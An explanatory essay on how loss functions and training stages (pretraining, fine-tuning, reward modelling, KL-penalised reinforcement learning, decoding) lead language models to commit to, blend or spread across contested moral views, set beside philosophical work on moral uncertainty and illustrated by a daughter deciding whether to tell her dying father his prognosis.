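# How training objectives choose between committing to one moral view and hedging across many

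## Contested questions, moral views and how an assistant is trained

Informed people disagree about many of the moral questions that users ask AI assistants. An assistant may take one side, recommend something between the sides, give different users different answers, or describe the disagreement without taking a position. Its response depends partly on its training objective, the quantity that training pushes the model to raise or lower, even if its developers never considered the matter. Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty study the related question of how a person should act when she does not know which moral view is correct. Some hold that she should follow the view she finds most credible, while others hold that she should hedge by giving weight to several views at once.

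### A dying father and two moral views

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether she should tell her dying father his prognosis. On one view, honesty comes first, and he has a claim to the truth about his own life. Fortunato, Scharf and colleagues (2026) defend something close to this in *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma* for patients with an incurable brain cancer, arguing that patients cannot make their own choices about treatment without the information. On the other view, his welfare comes first, and she should spare him news that would only frighten him. Relatives often reason this way. In *Delivering serious news in palliative care and its relationship with moral distress*, palliative care physicians reported that their most frequent source of moral conflict was withholding information at the family's request.

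Part of the dispute is about facts. Fortunato and colleagues cite a cohort of 672 patients with advanced cancer whose hopefulness had risen three months after a discussion about the end of life. If the father would react like that, the welfare view might also favour telling him. Moral uncertainty remains even when the facts are known. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate it with Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money can do but not whether she is obliged to give it away. We can likewise assume that the daughter knows the full prognosis would distress her father.

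Three terms from this literature help state her problem precisely. A moral theory is a way of assessing a decision-maker's options. It can be a whole system, such as utilitarianism, or a single consideration, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die, so the honesty view and the welfare view both count. A credence is a degree of belief in a theory, from 0 to 1. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a theory. The numbers in this example are invented. The honesty view has a credence of 0.6 and the welfare view 0.4, and the choiceworthiness of her options is as follows:

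| What the daughter does | Honesty view (credence 0.6) | Welfare view (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Tells him everything | 10 | 0 |
| Asks him first how much he wants to know | 8 | 8 |
| Says nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Tells him a half-truth | 3 | 3 |

The table's scores imply that the gap between 8 and 3 is larger than the gap between 10 and 8, although some theories may only rank options. MacAskill and colleagues suggest Kant's ethics as an example, in which murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes little sense to ask by how much. The scores also equate 10 points of honesty with 10 points of welfare. This is an intertheoretic comparison, a judgement of how much is at stake on one theory relative to another, and philosophers dispute whether such comparisons are possible.

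Two of the four options are compromises that each view ranks between its best and worst options, but they are very different. Asking first falls slightly short of the best option under the honesty view, since he may choose not to know, and under the welfare view, since the question itself may alarm him. Clinicians have converged on a similar approach. Etkind, Weetman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving communication of prognostic uncertainty in advanced illness*, reviewed 205 studies and found that most patients want openness but some do not want to know. They recommend finding out each patient's preference, and they describe a technique called "ask-tell-ask", which starts by asking what the patient already knows.

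Real caregivers also tell half-truths. In *Communication issues between caregivers and patients with concealment of advanced-stage cancer*, one daughter recalls telling her father that his morphine was a painkiller without naming the drug. Another went further and blamed haemorrhoids for symptoms of advanced rectal cancer. Some caregivers in the study suspected that the patient knew anyway. The half-truth gets a 3 in both columns because a father in that position hasn't been told the truth and doesn't have peace of mind either.

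If the daughter tossed a fair coin between telling him everything and saying nothing, the expected score would be 5 on each view, which is better than the half-truth on both. No coin toss, fair or weighted, can match asking first, because its two expected scores always add up to 10, while asking first scores 8 on each view. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, describe a case with the same structure. A doctor has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee, and thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare counts fully or not at all. The whole vial would bring the woman to a welfare level of 50 or the chimpanzee to 100, while half each would leave both at 49. Splitting the vial is slightly wrong on either theory, whereas giving all of it to either patient is extremely wrong on one of them.

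### Credences and population shares

The 0.6 in the table is one agent's degree of belief in the honesty view, not the share of people who hold it. That share depends on who is counted. Ghoshal, Salins and colleagues (2019), in *To Tell or Not to Tell*, asked 250 cancer patients and 250 family caregivers at an Indian hospital what patients should learn. Among the patients, 72.8% preferred full disclosure of their expected length of survival, while 8.8% of the caregivers wanted their patients to have it. Across both groups, the figure is 40.8%. Preferences also vary by region. *Communication in Cancer Care in Asia* cites a systematic review in which Asian patients wanted to discuss their life expectancy less than Western patients did, and a study of 590 American patients with metastatic cancer, 71% of whom wanted to know theirs.

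These figures bear only indirectly on the daughter's credence, so she could learn them all and keep it at 0.6. A patient who wants to know how long he has left is stating a preference about his own case, not a moral theory. The Indian sample also probably leans towards openness, because some families stopped patients from taking part. MacAskill and colleagues largely set aside the separate question of how far anyone should revise a moral belief on learning that others disagree.

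Moral theories can be compared to voters, but voters in an ordinary election count equally, while theories count in proportion to the agent's credence in them. A weighted vote is therefore a better comparison. For an assistant, credences need support from moral argument, while population shares need a survey and a decision about whom to survey. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, insist on this decision and use a small example to show what goes wrong without it. In the example, two groups are the same size, and an option is favoured by 80% of one and 20% of the other. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still reports 50% overall, which exactly matches the combined population.

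### Five behaviours

Faced with the daughter's question, an assistant could commit, blend, spread, survey or weigh.

An assistant commits when it gives one view's preferred answer, such as "tell him everything", every time someone asks. It blends when it gives a single answer that lies between the views, and the table includes a good one and a bad one. An assistant that spreads gives different views' answers on different runs. Out of 1,000 people with the same question, it might advise 600 to tell everything and 400 to say nothing. An assistant that surveys gives one answer that describes both views and their reasons. Surveying has no score in the table because the daughter still has to choose.

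Weighing means choosing the answer with the highest value averaged over the views, a rule philosophers call maximising expected choiceworthiness. With the credences above, telling everything averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Asking first averages 8, silence 4 and the half-truth 3, so an assistant that weighs will recommend asking first. That answer is a compromise, but weighing does not always produce one. If asking first were worth only 5 on each view, telling everything would have the highest average, at 6. Someone who saw only that answer could not tell whether the assistant had weighed the views, was committed to honesty, or had followed My Favourite Theory, the rule of doing what the most credible theory permits. Unlike the other four behaviours, which are visible in the answers themselves, weighing is a way of arriving at an answer.

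Every option on this list except commitment counts as hedging, but the options affect the family differently. Spreading answers in proportion to the credences has an average value of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2. That is less than committing to honesty and far less than asking first, but more than the half-truth. Spreading is also balanced only across many callers. Each daughter gets one-sided advice and has no way of knowing that the next caller will hear the opposite.

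Researchers on pluralistic alignment, which tries to make AI systems reflect human disagreement, use related terms. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims. Overton pluralism means covering the range of views people hold, which is close to surveying. Distributional pluralism means giving each response as often as a population does, which is close to spreading in proportion to population shares. Steerable pluralism means following whatever perspective the user specifies, which amounts to committing on request.

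### A model as a distribution over answers

Any of these behaviours can come out of a language model because a model does not store one answer to each question. As Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of his course on model training, it assigns probabilities to text, broken into short chunks known as tokens. Given the text so far, it produces a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

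P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

Many differently worded answers make the same recommendation. Adding up their probabilities gives the chance that the assistant will tell the daughter to disclose everything, to ask first, and so on. Like a credence or a population share, this chance could be 0.6, but it measures how often the assistant gives a certain kind of answer. An assistant that commits puts nearly all its probability on one recommendation, while one that spreads divides it between two or more. An assistant that surveys can concentrate its probability as much as one that commits, but on answers that describe both views.

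Training shapes this distribution in stages, and each stage can favour one behaviour over another.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text that often contains between 5 and 50 trillion tokens, by Lambert's figures. Some of the people who wrote that text believe in telling dying people everything and others do not, so a model that predicts the text well must assign some probability to each view. Those probabilities reflect who writes and what developers collect, so they don't necessarily match how common each view is among the public.

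In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example questions with the answers they want and raise the probability of those answers token by token. The model's behaviour then depends largely on these examples. It learns to commit to one view if they all recommend full disclosure, and to describe both sides if they all do that. If six in ten recommend disclosure and four in ten recommend silence, the training loss is lowest when the model reproduces that split, because the loss is a form of forward KL, which penalises a model for missing anything the examples contain.

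Reward modelling replaces examples with comparisons. Annotators, or AI systems standing in for them, see two answers to a question and choose the better one. A second model learns to score each answer so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one answer would be chosen over the other. Answers that survey several views will score well if annotators like even-handed overviews, but not if they like decisive advice. In the standard recipe, an answer gets one score regardless of who judged it, so when a patient and a caregiver disagree, both judgments affect the same score.

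Reinforcement learning then has the model write answers, scores them and makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this stage works on whole responses and also teaches the model what to avoid, whereas fine-tuning only supplies tokens to imitate. A penalty, whose strength is written β, usually discourages the model from moving far from the reference model it started as. Reward minus penalty is a form of reverse KL, which penalises a model for producing what the target lacks and penalises omissions less. Lambert notes in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that some recent recipes drop the penalty.

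With a weak penalty, a slight preference among annotators can become a near-certainty in the model. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of cultural disagreements such as individualism versus collectivism. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions early in their first pass through the data. With more training, they also became worse at giving the other side's answer when a prompt explicitly asked for it. Looking only at default answers would miss this loss from committing to one view. Commercial training mixes many aims and would rarely be this one-sided.

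### Decoding and repeated runs

The last stage, decoding, happens each time someone uses the model. A decoding rule turns the model's probabilities into text, either by taking the most probable token at each step or by drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw. Near zero, the most probable token is almost always chosen, and higher values make the others more likely. Decoding can therefore make a model that spreads probability across several views look committed to one, but it is much harder to do the reverse. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) points out that temperature only adds randomness to the distribution a model already has, and that running one model many times is no substitute for asking many people.

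Models often give the same answer when asked a moral question repeatedly. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put questions about healthcare decisions to 19 model configurations ten times each. The median model gave its own most common answer in 63% to 84% of runs, depending on the question, so answers still varied somewhat. Yes-or-no verdicts vary less. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), they changed across three runs on at most 7 of 100 scenarios for any configuration of five frontier models. Some of that stability comes from the set-up, since several models ran at temperature zero and the prompt required a verdict rather than a survey of views. But *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that even when models can express indecision over moral dilemmas, they do so far less often than human respondents.

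In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) traced this concentration through the stages of training. Their tasks had no moral content. A model had to draw one option per run according to stated odds, and they measured how far its draws fell from those odds on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible). For OLMo-2, a model family whose developers published every stage, the distance rose from 0.236 after pretraining to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after direct preference optimisation (which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model) and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

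OpenAI's older model GPT-4o chose A in all 200 runs when asked to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%. On some tasks it preferred one option so strongly that a 70/30 split would have needed a sampling temperature of about 17, and the interface allows at most 2. But when Jang and colleagues asked the same model to describe the distribution in a single answer, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

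## How a loss function picks one answer, an average or the whole spread

When GPT-4o chose A in the 70/30 task, it made a point forecast, which names a single outcome. Its other response, stating odds of 70% and 30%, was a probabilistic forecast, which gives every outcome a probability. Statisticians grade both kinds with a loss function, a formula that calculates a penalty from the forecast and the actual outcome. The best forecast has the lowest average penalty, so different formulas can favor different forecasts even when the forecaster has the same information. Similarly, a model trained on divided opinions may learn one side's answer, something in between or the whole range of answers, depending on the loss function and what the model can output.

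### Three losses for a single answer

Suppose we could place every written answer to the daughter's question on a line, from full disclosure at −3 to complete silence at 3. Sixty per cent of the answers cluster around −3 and forty per cent around 3, with a little variation inside each cluster. As a formula, the target is

p = 0.6 N(−3, 0.5²) + 0.4 N(3, 0.5²)

where N(m, s²) is a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve also known as a Gaussian, with mean m and standard deviation s. The model has to output one number, and training compares it with answers drawn at random from p.

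| Number the model outputs | Chance of landing within 0.1 of the drawn answer | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (the mode) | 9.5% | 2.64 | 14.65 |
| −2.52 (the median) | 6.0% | 2.55 | 12.56 |
| −0.6 (the mean) | 0.0001% | 2.88 | 8.89 |
| 3 (the smaller peak) | 6.3% | 3.76 | 21.85 |

Zero-one loss is 0 for a hit and 1 for a miss, so the best output is the mode, at −3. A near miss has the same loss as a distant one, so it doesn't matter where the other 40% of answers are. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) reports that when the outcomes are separate options, zero-one loss is essentially the only loss that always leads to the mode. On a continuous line, an exact hit has probability zero, so the table counts hits within 0.1. The same paper cites a 2014 proof by Heinrich that no loss function picks out the mode for continuous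 distributions in general.

Absolute loss is the distance between the output and the drawn answer. Its best output is the median, which has half the probability on each side and here sits on the inner edge of the larger cluster. Squared loss is the square of that distance, so large errors dominate. Its best output is the mean, 0.6 × (−3) + 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. The target is about 100,000 times less dense there than at −3, so hardly anyone wrote such an answer, but it has the lowest average squared error because it is not very far from either cluster.

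If the share of answers favouring disclosure fell from 51% to 49%, the mode would move from −3 to 3 and the median from about −1.97 to 1.97, while the mean would only move from −0.06 to 0.06. A model trained with zero-one or absolute loss could therefore switch from one answer to the other after a tiny change in the data. But the mean is more sensitive to distance. Moving the smaller cluster from 3 to 30 would raise the mean to 10.2 and leave the mode and median unchanged.

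*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that comparing forecasters can mislead when the loss isn't matched to the task. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and three forecasters. A statistician knew the process behind the values and forecast their true mean, an optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61. But the pessimist had the lowest absolute error, 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist had the lowest relative error. A fourth forecaster, who knew what the statistician knew but adapted each forecast to the loss in use, matched or beat all three on every measure. Gneiting concludes that a forecaster needs to know either the loss or which feature of the distribution to report, such as the mean. Someone who asks an assistant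 for the "best" answer to a contested question likewise specifies neither.

The average of two good answers can also be a bad answer. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, studied neural networks that work out how to set a robot arm's joints so that the hand reaches a given point. Two different settings may both work, but a network trained with squared loss learns their average, which may put the hand somewhere else. The position −0.6 has a similar problem. It means telling the father part of the truth, which is closer to the half-truth that both views rated 3 than to asking him first, which both rated 8. Asking first isn't on the line. Squared loss finds a point between the views without any information about how either view would rate it.

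### Log loss and the full split

A model that outputs probabilities can represent the whole spread of answers instead of a single point. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer that came up. Suppose the answer is "tell him everything" in 60% of the examples and "say nothing" in the other 40%. With natural logarithms, which measure loss in nats, the average loss is 0.673 for a model that reports 60/40, 0.693 for 50/50, 0.984 for 90/10 and 1.848 for 99/1. A model that gives "say nothing" zero probability has an infinite loss as soon as one example has that answer.

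A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting the true probabilities is the only way to get the lowest average penalty. Log loss is strictly proper, but some natural-looking alternatives are not. For example, if the penalty were one minus the probability given to the correct answer and the true probabilities were 60/40, reporting 60/40 would give an average penalty of 0.48 and reporting 100/0 only 0.40. The model would therefore do better to commit to the likelier answer. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, adds that log loss and its rescaled versions are the only strictly proper rules that depend solely on the probability of what actually happened. This means training can score a model on the probability it gave the actual text, without checking the probabilities it gave to alternatives.

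Squared loss can recover the full split too, if the output is a set of probabilities. It leads to a blend when the output is a position between the views. Bishop's paper covers the case in which each example is a list with a 1 for the option chosen and a 0 for every other. If "tell him everything" is (1, 0) and "say nothing" is (0, 1), the average of the examples is (0.6, 0.4), which is the whole distribution.

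Aboulalaâ treats decoding as a separate decision with its own loss. Choosing the most probable text corresponds to zero-one loss, whereas minimum Bayes risk decoding uses a measure of how similar two texts are. The most probable text can be very unusual. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it comes up only about three times in 100,000. The most probable text may also come from the less common view. If 600 advisers recommend disclosure in 600 different wordings and 400 recommend silence in the same sentence, the most probable answer is to say nothing, although most of the advisers recommend disclosure.

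### Forward and reverse KL

In the two-answer example, the model that reports 90/10 loses 0.984 − 0.673 = 0.311 nats more than it needs to. This excess is the forward KL divergence from the target p to the model q. Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse KL:

Forward KL: KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) [log p(x) − log q(x)]

Reverse KL: KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) [log q(x) − log p(x)]

The sums run over all possible answers x, and integrals replace them if the answers lie on a continuous line. The names "forward" and "reverse" assume that the target is fixed and training adjusts the model, as *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) notes. Both quantities are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Forward KL is an average over the target, so it becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to an answer that the target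 contains. Reverse KL is an average over the model's answers, so an answer the model never gives adds nothing to it, however common in the target.

The difference matters most when the model can't match the target. For example, a single Gaussian can't match the two clusters on the line from earlier. The table gives both divergences, in nats, for three candidate Gaussians.

| Single Gaussian | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
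|---|---|---|
| Mean −0.6, standard deviation 2.98 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Mean −3, standard deviation 0.5 | 28.1 | 0.51 |
| Mean 3, standard deviation 0.5 | 42.5 | 0.92 |

Under forward KL, the best Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the target. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) explains this general result. Here the mean is −0.6. The variance is 8.89, which is the sum of 0.5² for the spread inside each cluster and 0.6 × 2.4² + 0.4 × 3.6² for the distance of the clusters from the mean, so the standard deviation is about 2.98. The lowest average squared error was also 8.89 because, as Bishop shows, minimising squared error is the same as maximising the probability of the data under a Gaussian. The resulting curve is so wide that about 49% of its probability lies between −2 and 2, where the target has only 2.3%.

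Under reverse KL, the best Gaussian covers only the larger peak. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that if a target consists of separate clusters, the reverse KL of matching just one of them is −log of that cluster's weight. In this example, that is −log 0.6 = 0.51 for the larger peak and −log 0.4 = 0.92 for the smaller. The formula is almost exact here because the peaks are 12 standard deviations apart. Moving the smaller peak further away would not increase the reverse KL.

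The larger peak gives a lower loss, but training may not reach it. Training changes a model in small steps that lower the loss, and each peak is a local minimum, where any small step raises the loss. A Gaussian that starts near 3 will probably stay there, with a loss of 0.92 nats, because moving to −3 would take it through a region where the target has almost no probability. The starting point can therefore determine which view the model adopts. Minka found the same pair of local minima in a small example with two linked variables.

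When a model can fit only one peak of the target, reverse KL favors the peak with the most total probability, even if another is taller. Minka illustrates this with a target that has one tall, narrow peak and one short, wide one. Zero-one loss instead favors the single most probable answer, which in the case of the 1,000 advisers was a sentence recommending silence. A model that had to represent only one camp, but could reproduce all of that camp's wordings, would have the lower reverse KL if it chose disclosure, because 600 advisers recommended disclosure and 400 recommended silence. In Minka's view, none of these approximations is inherently better than the others, and the choice depends on which properties of the target someone wants to keep.

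### Why training on text minimises forward KL

Developers train language models on text with cross-entropy loss, which is log loss averaged over the tokens in the data. Its link to forward KL takes one step. Let p be the distribution of texts in the training data and q the model. Then

KL(p ‖ q) = (average of log p(x)) − (average of log q(x))

where both averages are over the training data. The first average is a fixed property of the data, so training can only change the second, and minus that second average is the log loss. Because the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, the loss for a whole text is the total of the losses for its tokens. Aboulalaâ derives this for pretraining, and Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course, does so for supervised fine-tuning.

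The direction of the KL divergence depends on where the texts come from. With a fixed dataset, the loss is an average over the data, which gives a forward KL. In reinforcement learning with a penalty, the model writes the answers itself, which gives a reverse KL to a target distribution that the reward has reshaped.

The single Gaussian is a poor guide to language models because it can have only one peak. We therefore can't conclude from it that supervised fine-tuning makes a model blend moral views and reinforcement learning makes it commit to one.

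### What changes when the model is flexible

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tests forward and reverse KL on two kinds of model, using a target with two peaks. When the model was a single Gaussian, reverse KL fit one peak and forward KL spread across both. When the model had a separate probability for each of many outcomes, it came close to the target under either divergence. The usual contrast between "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" holds when the model family is too restricted to reach a divergence of zero. If the model can match the target exactly, that match is the best solution under both divergences.

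Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, had reached a similar conclusion for distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. A language model computes a raw score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts each score according to the gradient, which measures how the loss changes as the score changes. For an option to which the target gives probability p and the model q, the gradients are:

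Forward KL: q − p

Reverse KL: q × [log(q / p) − KL(q ‖ p)]

Wu and colleagues proved that, under either divergence, the gradients for all options are zero only when the model equals the target. Training therefore can't get permanently stuck anywhere else, whereas the single Gaussian got stuck at 3.

The factor q at the front of the reverse gradient still matters in practice. Suppose 40% of the target recommends silence and the model gives silence only 1%. Forward KL pushes its score up with a strength of 0.39, and reverse KL with a strength of about 0.04. If the model starts at 0.1%, the forward push is 0.40 and the reverse push is less than 0.007. A view with too little probability does recover under reverse KL, but it takes longer the lower that probability starts. Wu and colleagues found that both divergences had matched small made-up target distributions after 200 training passes, but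 distillation runs on real language models often stop after 10 or 20.

The contrast that disappears in theory can still appear in practice. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that the equivalence holds only if the student has enough capacity and training reaches the exact optimum, which rarely happens when a small model imitates a much larger one. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) finds that reverse KL tends to make the student's answers less varied than the teacher's. In theory, reverse KL makes them more varied when the student falls too far short of the teacher, but the paper's experiments with language models showed no average increase in variety.

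Evidence from reinforcement learning also suggests that the type of output matters. In *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, Chan, Silva and colleagues (2022) compared forward and reverse KL. In simple environments with continuous actions, such as how hard to push, forward KL could lead to more exploration but a worse final policy. When the actions were a set of separate options, the two did not differ significantly. Language models also choose from separate options (tokens), but they have far more of them, and each choice affects the next.

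### Covering two views without blending them

Covering a target means giving probability to everything it contains. The wide Gaussian at −0.6 covers both views but also blends them, because a single Gaussian can only cover two distant peaks by also giving probability to the answers between them. A more flexible model can cover both without blending, such as the one Bishop built by having a network output the weights, centres and widths of several Gaussians instead of a single number. Two Gaussians could reproduce the target here, and almost every answer drawn from the model would then belong to one of the two clusters.

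A language model that fits divided text perfectly should also give each answer as often as it appears in the data. Writing one token at a time doesn't mix the views, because each token depends on the ones before it. An answer that opens with "He has a right to know" will usually go on to recommend disclosure. Aboulalaâ shows that sampling each token from the model's unaltered probabilities produces whole texts exactly as often as the model's distribution implies. If one in ten answers in the data recommends a compromise, such as asking him first, then one in ten sampled answers should too.

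These proportions depend on the context. Suppose half of the text comes from a forum where 90% of answers favour disclosure and half from one where 30% do. The overall figure is 60%, but a prompt that clearly resembles the first forum should get disclosure 90% of the time. A model can therefore look committed in one setting and divided in another without any change in its training. As Aboulalaâ stresses, its probabilities are estimates of how often people write something, not degrees of belief.

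Real models fit their data imperfectly, and the errors may favour one side. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained on problems that each appeared twice, once with the correct answer and once with a corrupted one. A model that matched these frequencies would split its probability evenly between correct and false answers. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct answer about 55% of the probability shared between it and all the possible false answers. That share fell to about 43% when the false answers followed a rule that the models could learn. Moral questions have no comparable answer key, but the result suggests that a model might favour a view more if its supporters argue in a more regular and predictable way.

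Jang and colleagues found the concentration they had traced through the later stages of training on real opinion-survey questions too. They gave an instruction-tuned model short descriptions of imaginary people and had it answer as each person would. They ran 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each. For 57 combinations the model gave the same answer every time, and for 80 it gave its most common answer in more than 90% of runs. When they swapped the odds of A and B in the 70/30 task, the model switched to choosing B nearly every time.

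## Acting on the moral view one finds most credible

A model that nearly always gives the likelier answer treats a 70/30 split much like a 99/1 split. My Favourite Theory, the rule of doing what one's most credible theory permits, treats moral credences the same way. Under this rule, the daughter, whose credence in the honesty view is 0.6, should tell her father everything, just as she should if it were 0.99. Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people handle moral uncertainty like this, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and trying to live by that theory.

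### From Gracely to Gustafsson and Torpman

Theologians argued about moral uncertainty in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansenists told people to avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. When there are only two principles to consider, the Jesuit rule is very close to My Favourite Theory.

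Gracely (1996), in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*, defended the modern version of this approach. In his example, the most plausible ethical system mildly supports an action that a less plausible one strongly condemns. A cautious person might avoid the action. Gracely replied that ethical systems rest on fundamentally different views of the world, so it makes no sense to compare how strongly one supports an action with how strongly another opposes it. He concluded that people should act on the most defensible system.

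Lockhart gave the rule its name in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (Sepielli, 2006) describes the book as the first sustained discussion of how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. Lockhart started from a different principle, that one should do whatever one is most confident is permissible. Where rightness comes in degrees, he recommended maximising its expected value. Gustafsson and Torpman returned to Gracely's position in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014) but had to add clauses for ties and dominance.

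A simple version of the rule goes wrong when two theories tie for the highest credence. MacAskill and Ord imagine John, who is evenly split between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If the rule lets him do whatever either view permits, he may sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman add that, among equally credible theories, an agent may not rely on the one he has violated most recently. John violated the pro-choice view on Wednesday, so he can't rely on it on Thursday.

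The simple version also ignores less credible theories when the favourite ranks the options equally. Suppose the daughter has decided to tell her father, either at home or in a crowded waiting room. If the honesty view ranks the two equally and the welfare view ranks home higher, she has no reason to choose the waiting room, yet the simple version permits it. Gustafsson and Torpman rule out an option if some theory requires an alternative to it and no equally or more credible theory requires the option over that alternative. In effect, an agent whose favourite theory ranks the options equally consults her second favourite, then her third, and so on. MacAskill and Ord accept that these clauses solve both problems, but the clauses make the rule much less simple.

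### Doing without a common scale

My Favourite Theory requires only a ranking of theories by credence and a list of what the top theory permits, so the relative stakes on different theories don't affect its verdict. If we multiplied every number in the welfare column by 100, the daughter's favourite theory would still require her to tell him everything, but silence would now have the highest expected choiceworthiness, at 400 against about 325 for asking first.

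Gustafsson illustrates the difficulty of such comparisons with total and average utilitarianism. If a unit of total well-being counts the same as a unit of average well-being, the average view hardly matters, because a benefit to one person among eight billion raises the average by only an eight-billionth as much as the total. He argues that any other exchange rate seems arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues reject My Favourite Theory, but they grant that people who doubt such comparisons could see it as a virtue that the theory doesn't need them.

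The standard objection to the rule is that it ignores how much is at stake. Gustafsson illustrates the objection with two theories, T1 and T2, and a choice between going up and going down. T1 is slightly more credible than T2, and ε is a positive number below 1/4.

| | T1 (credence ½ + ε) | T2 (credence ½ − ε) |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 |
| Down | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory requires the agent to go up, because up is better on T1. Compared with going down, she gains one unit if T1 is true and loses three if T2 is true. The expected value of going up is

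(½ + ε) × 5 + (½ − ε) × 1 = 3 + 4ε

which is below 4, the value of going down on either theory. With the daughter's credences, ε is 0.1 and going up averages 3.4.

MacAskill and Ord give an example with higher stakes. Someone has 51% credence in the view that harming people is no worse than failing to prevent the same harm. On that view, she should seriously harm many people to spare others a slightly greater harm, and not doing so would be slightly wrong. She has 49% credence in a rival view, on which harming them would be gravely wrong. MacAskill and Ord consider it reckless for her to harm them.

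Defenders of My Favourite Theory reply that three units are more than one only if both theories use the same unit. Gustafsson assumes that each theory measures value on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the zero point and the size of a degree are conventions. If we divide T2's values by ten, it is still the same theory and still ranks down above up. But now only 0.3 is at stake on T2, so going up has the higher average. Words such as "slightly" and "gravely" don't avoid the problem, since a grave wrong on one theory may not match a grave wrong on another.

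However, the objection often needs only a rough common scale. My Favourite Theory never permits the daughter to ask her father how much he wants to know, because neither view ranks that option highest. It also forbids MacAskill and Ord's doctor from splitting the vial between her two patients. Yet asking first has the highest expected choiceworthiness whenever a point of welfare is worth between 0.375 and 6 points of honesty, so the daughter doesn't need an exact exchange rate to justify it. To block the objection here, a defender of the theory must hold, as Gracely did, that even a rough comparison is meaningless.

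### What counts as one theory

My Favourite Theory's verdicts also depend on how we divide moral opinion into theories, and this problem arises even without a common scale for comparing them. In MacAskill and Ord's example, Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which requires the killing, and 40% in a non-consequentialist theory, which forbids it, so My Favourite Theory requires her to kill. She then learns that what she called utilitarianism covers two slightly different theories, and she gives each 30%. The non-consequentialist theory is now her favourite, so she must refrain, even though both kinds of utilitarianism require the killing and her total credence in them is still 60%.

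The daughter's verdict flips just as easily. Suppose she distinguishes two honesty views, one on which patients need the truth to make their own choices and another on which keeping it from them is a form of deceit. The two views agree about her father but disagree about a patient who has no choices left to make. If she has a credence of 0.3 in each, the welfare view, at 0.4, becomes the one she finds most credible, and she should say nothing. The result was similar with the 1,000 advisers, where 600 different recommendations of disclosure lost to one sentence that 400 people had written.

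Gustafsson and Torpman respond that two theories count as versions of the same theory if and only if the agent is certain that she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. The daughter may therefore add her two honesty views together only if she is certain that she will never have to decide about a patient with no choices left. Otherwise, they count as separate theories and she should stay silent. How she should treat her father then depends on whether she might one day face a quite different decision.

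This principle also splits most people's credence into very small shares. MacAskill and Ord describe Tracy, who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. She doesn't know how much more, so she gives 1% credence to each of 98 versions and the remaining 2% to utilitarianism. She can choose a larger total benefit distributed unequally or a slightly smaller one distributed equally. All 98 versions of prioritarianism favour the equal distribution. But utilitarianism is the theory she finds most credible, so My Favourite Theory requires the larger total, although she is 98% certain that this is wrong.

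### My Favourite Option

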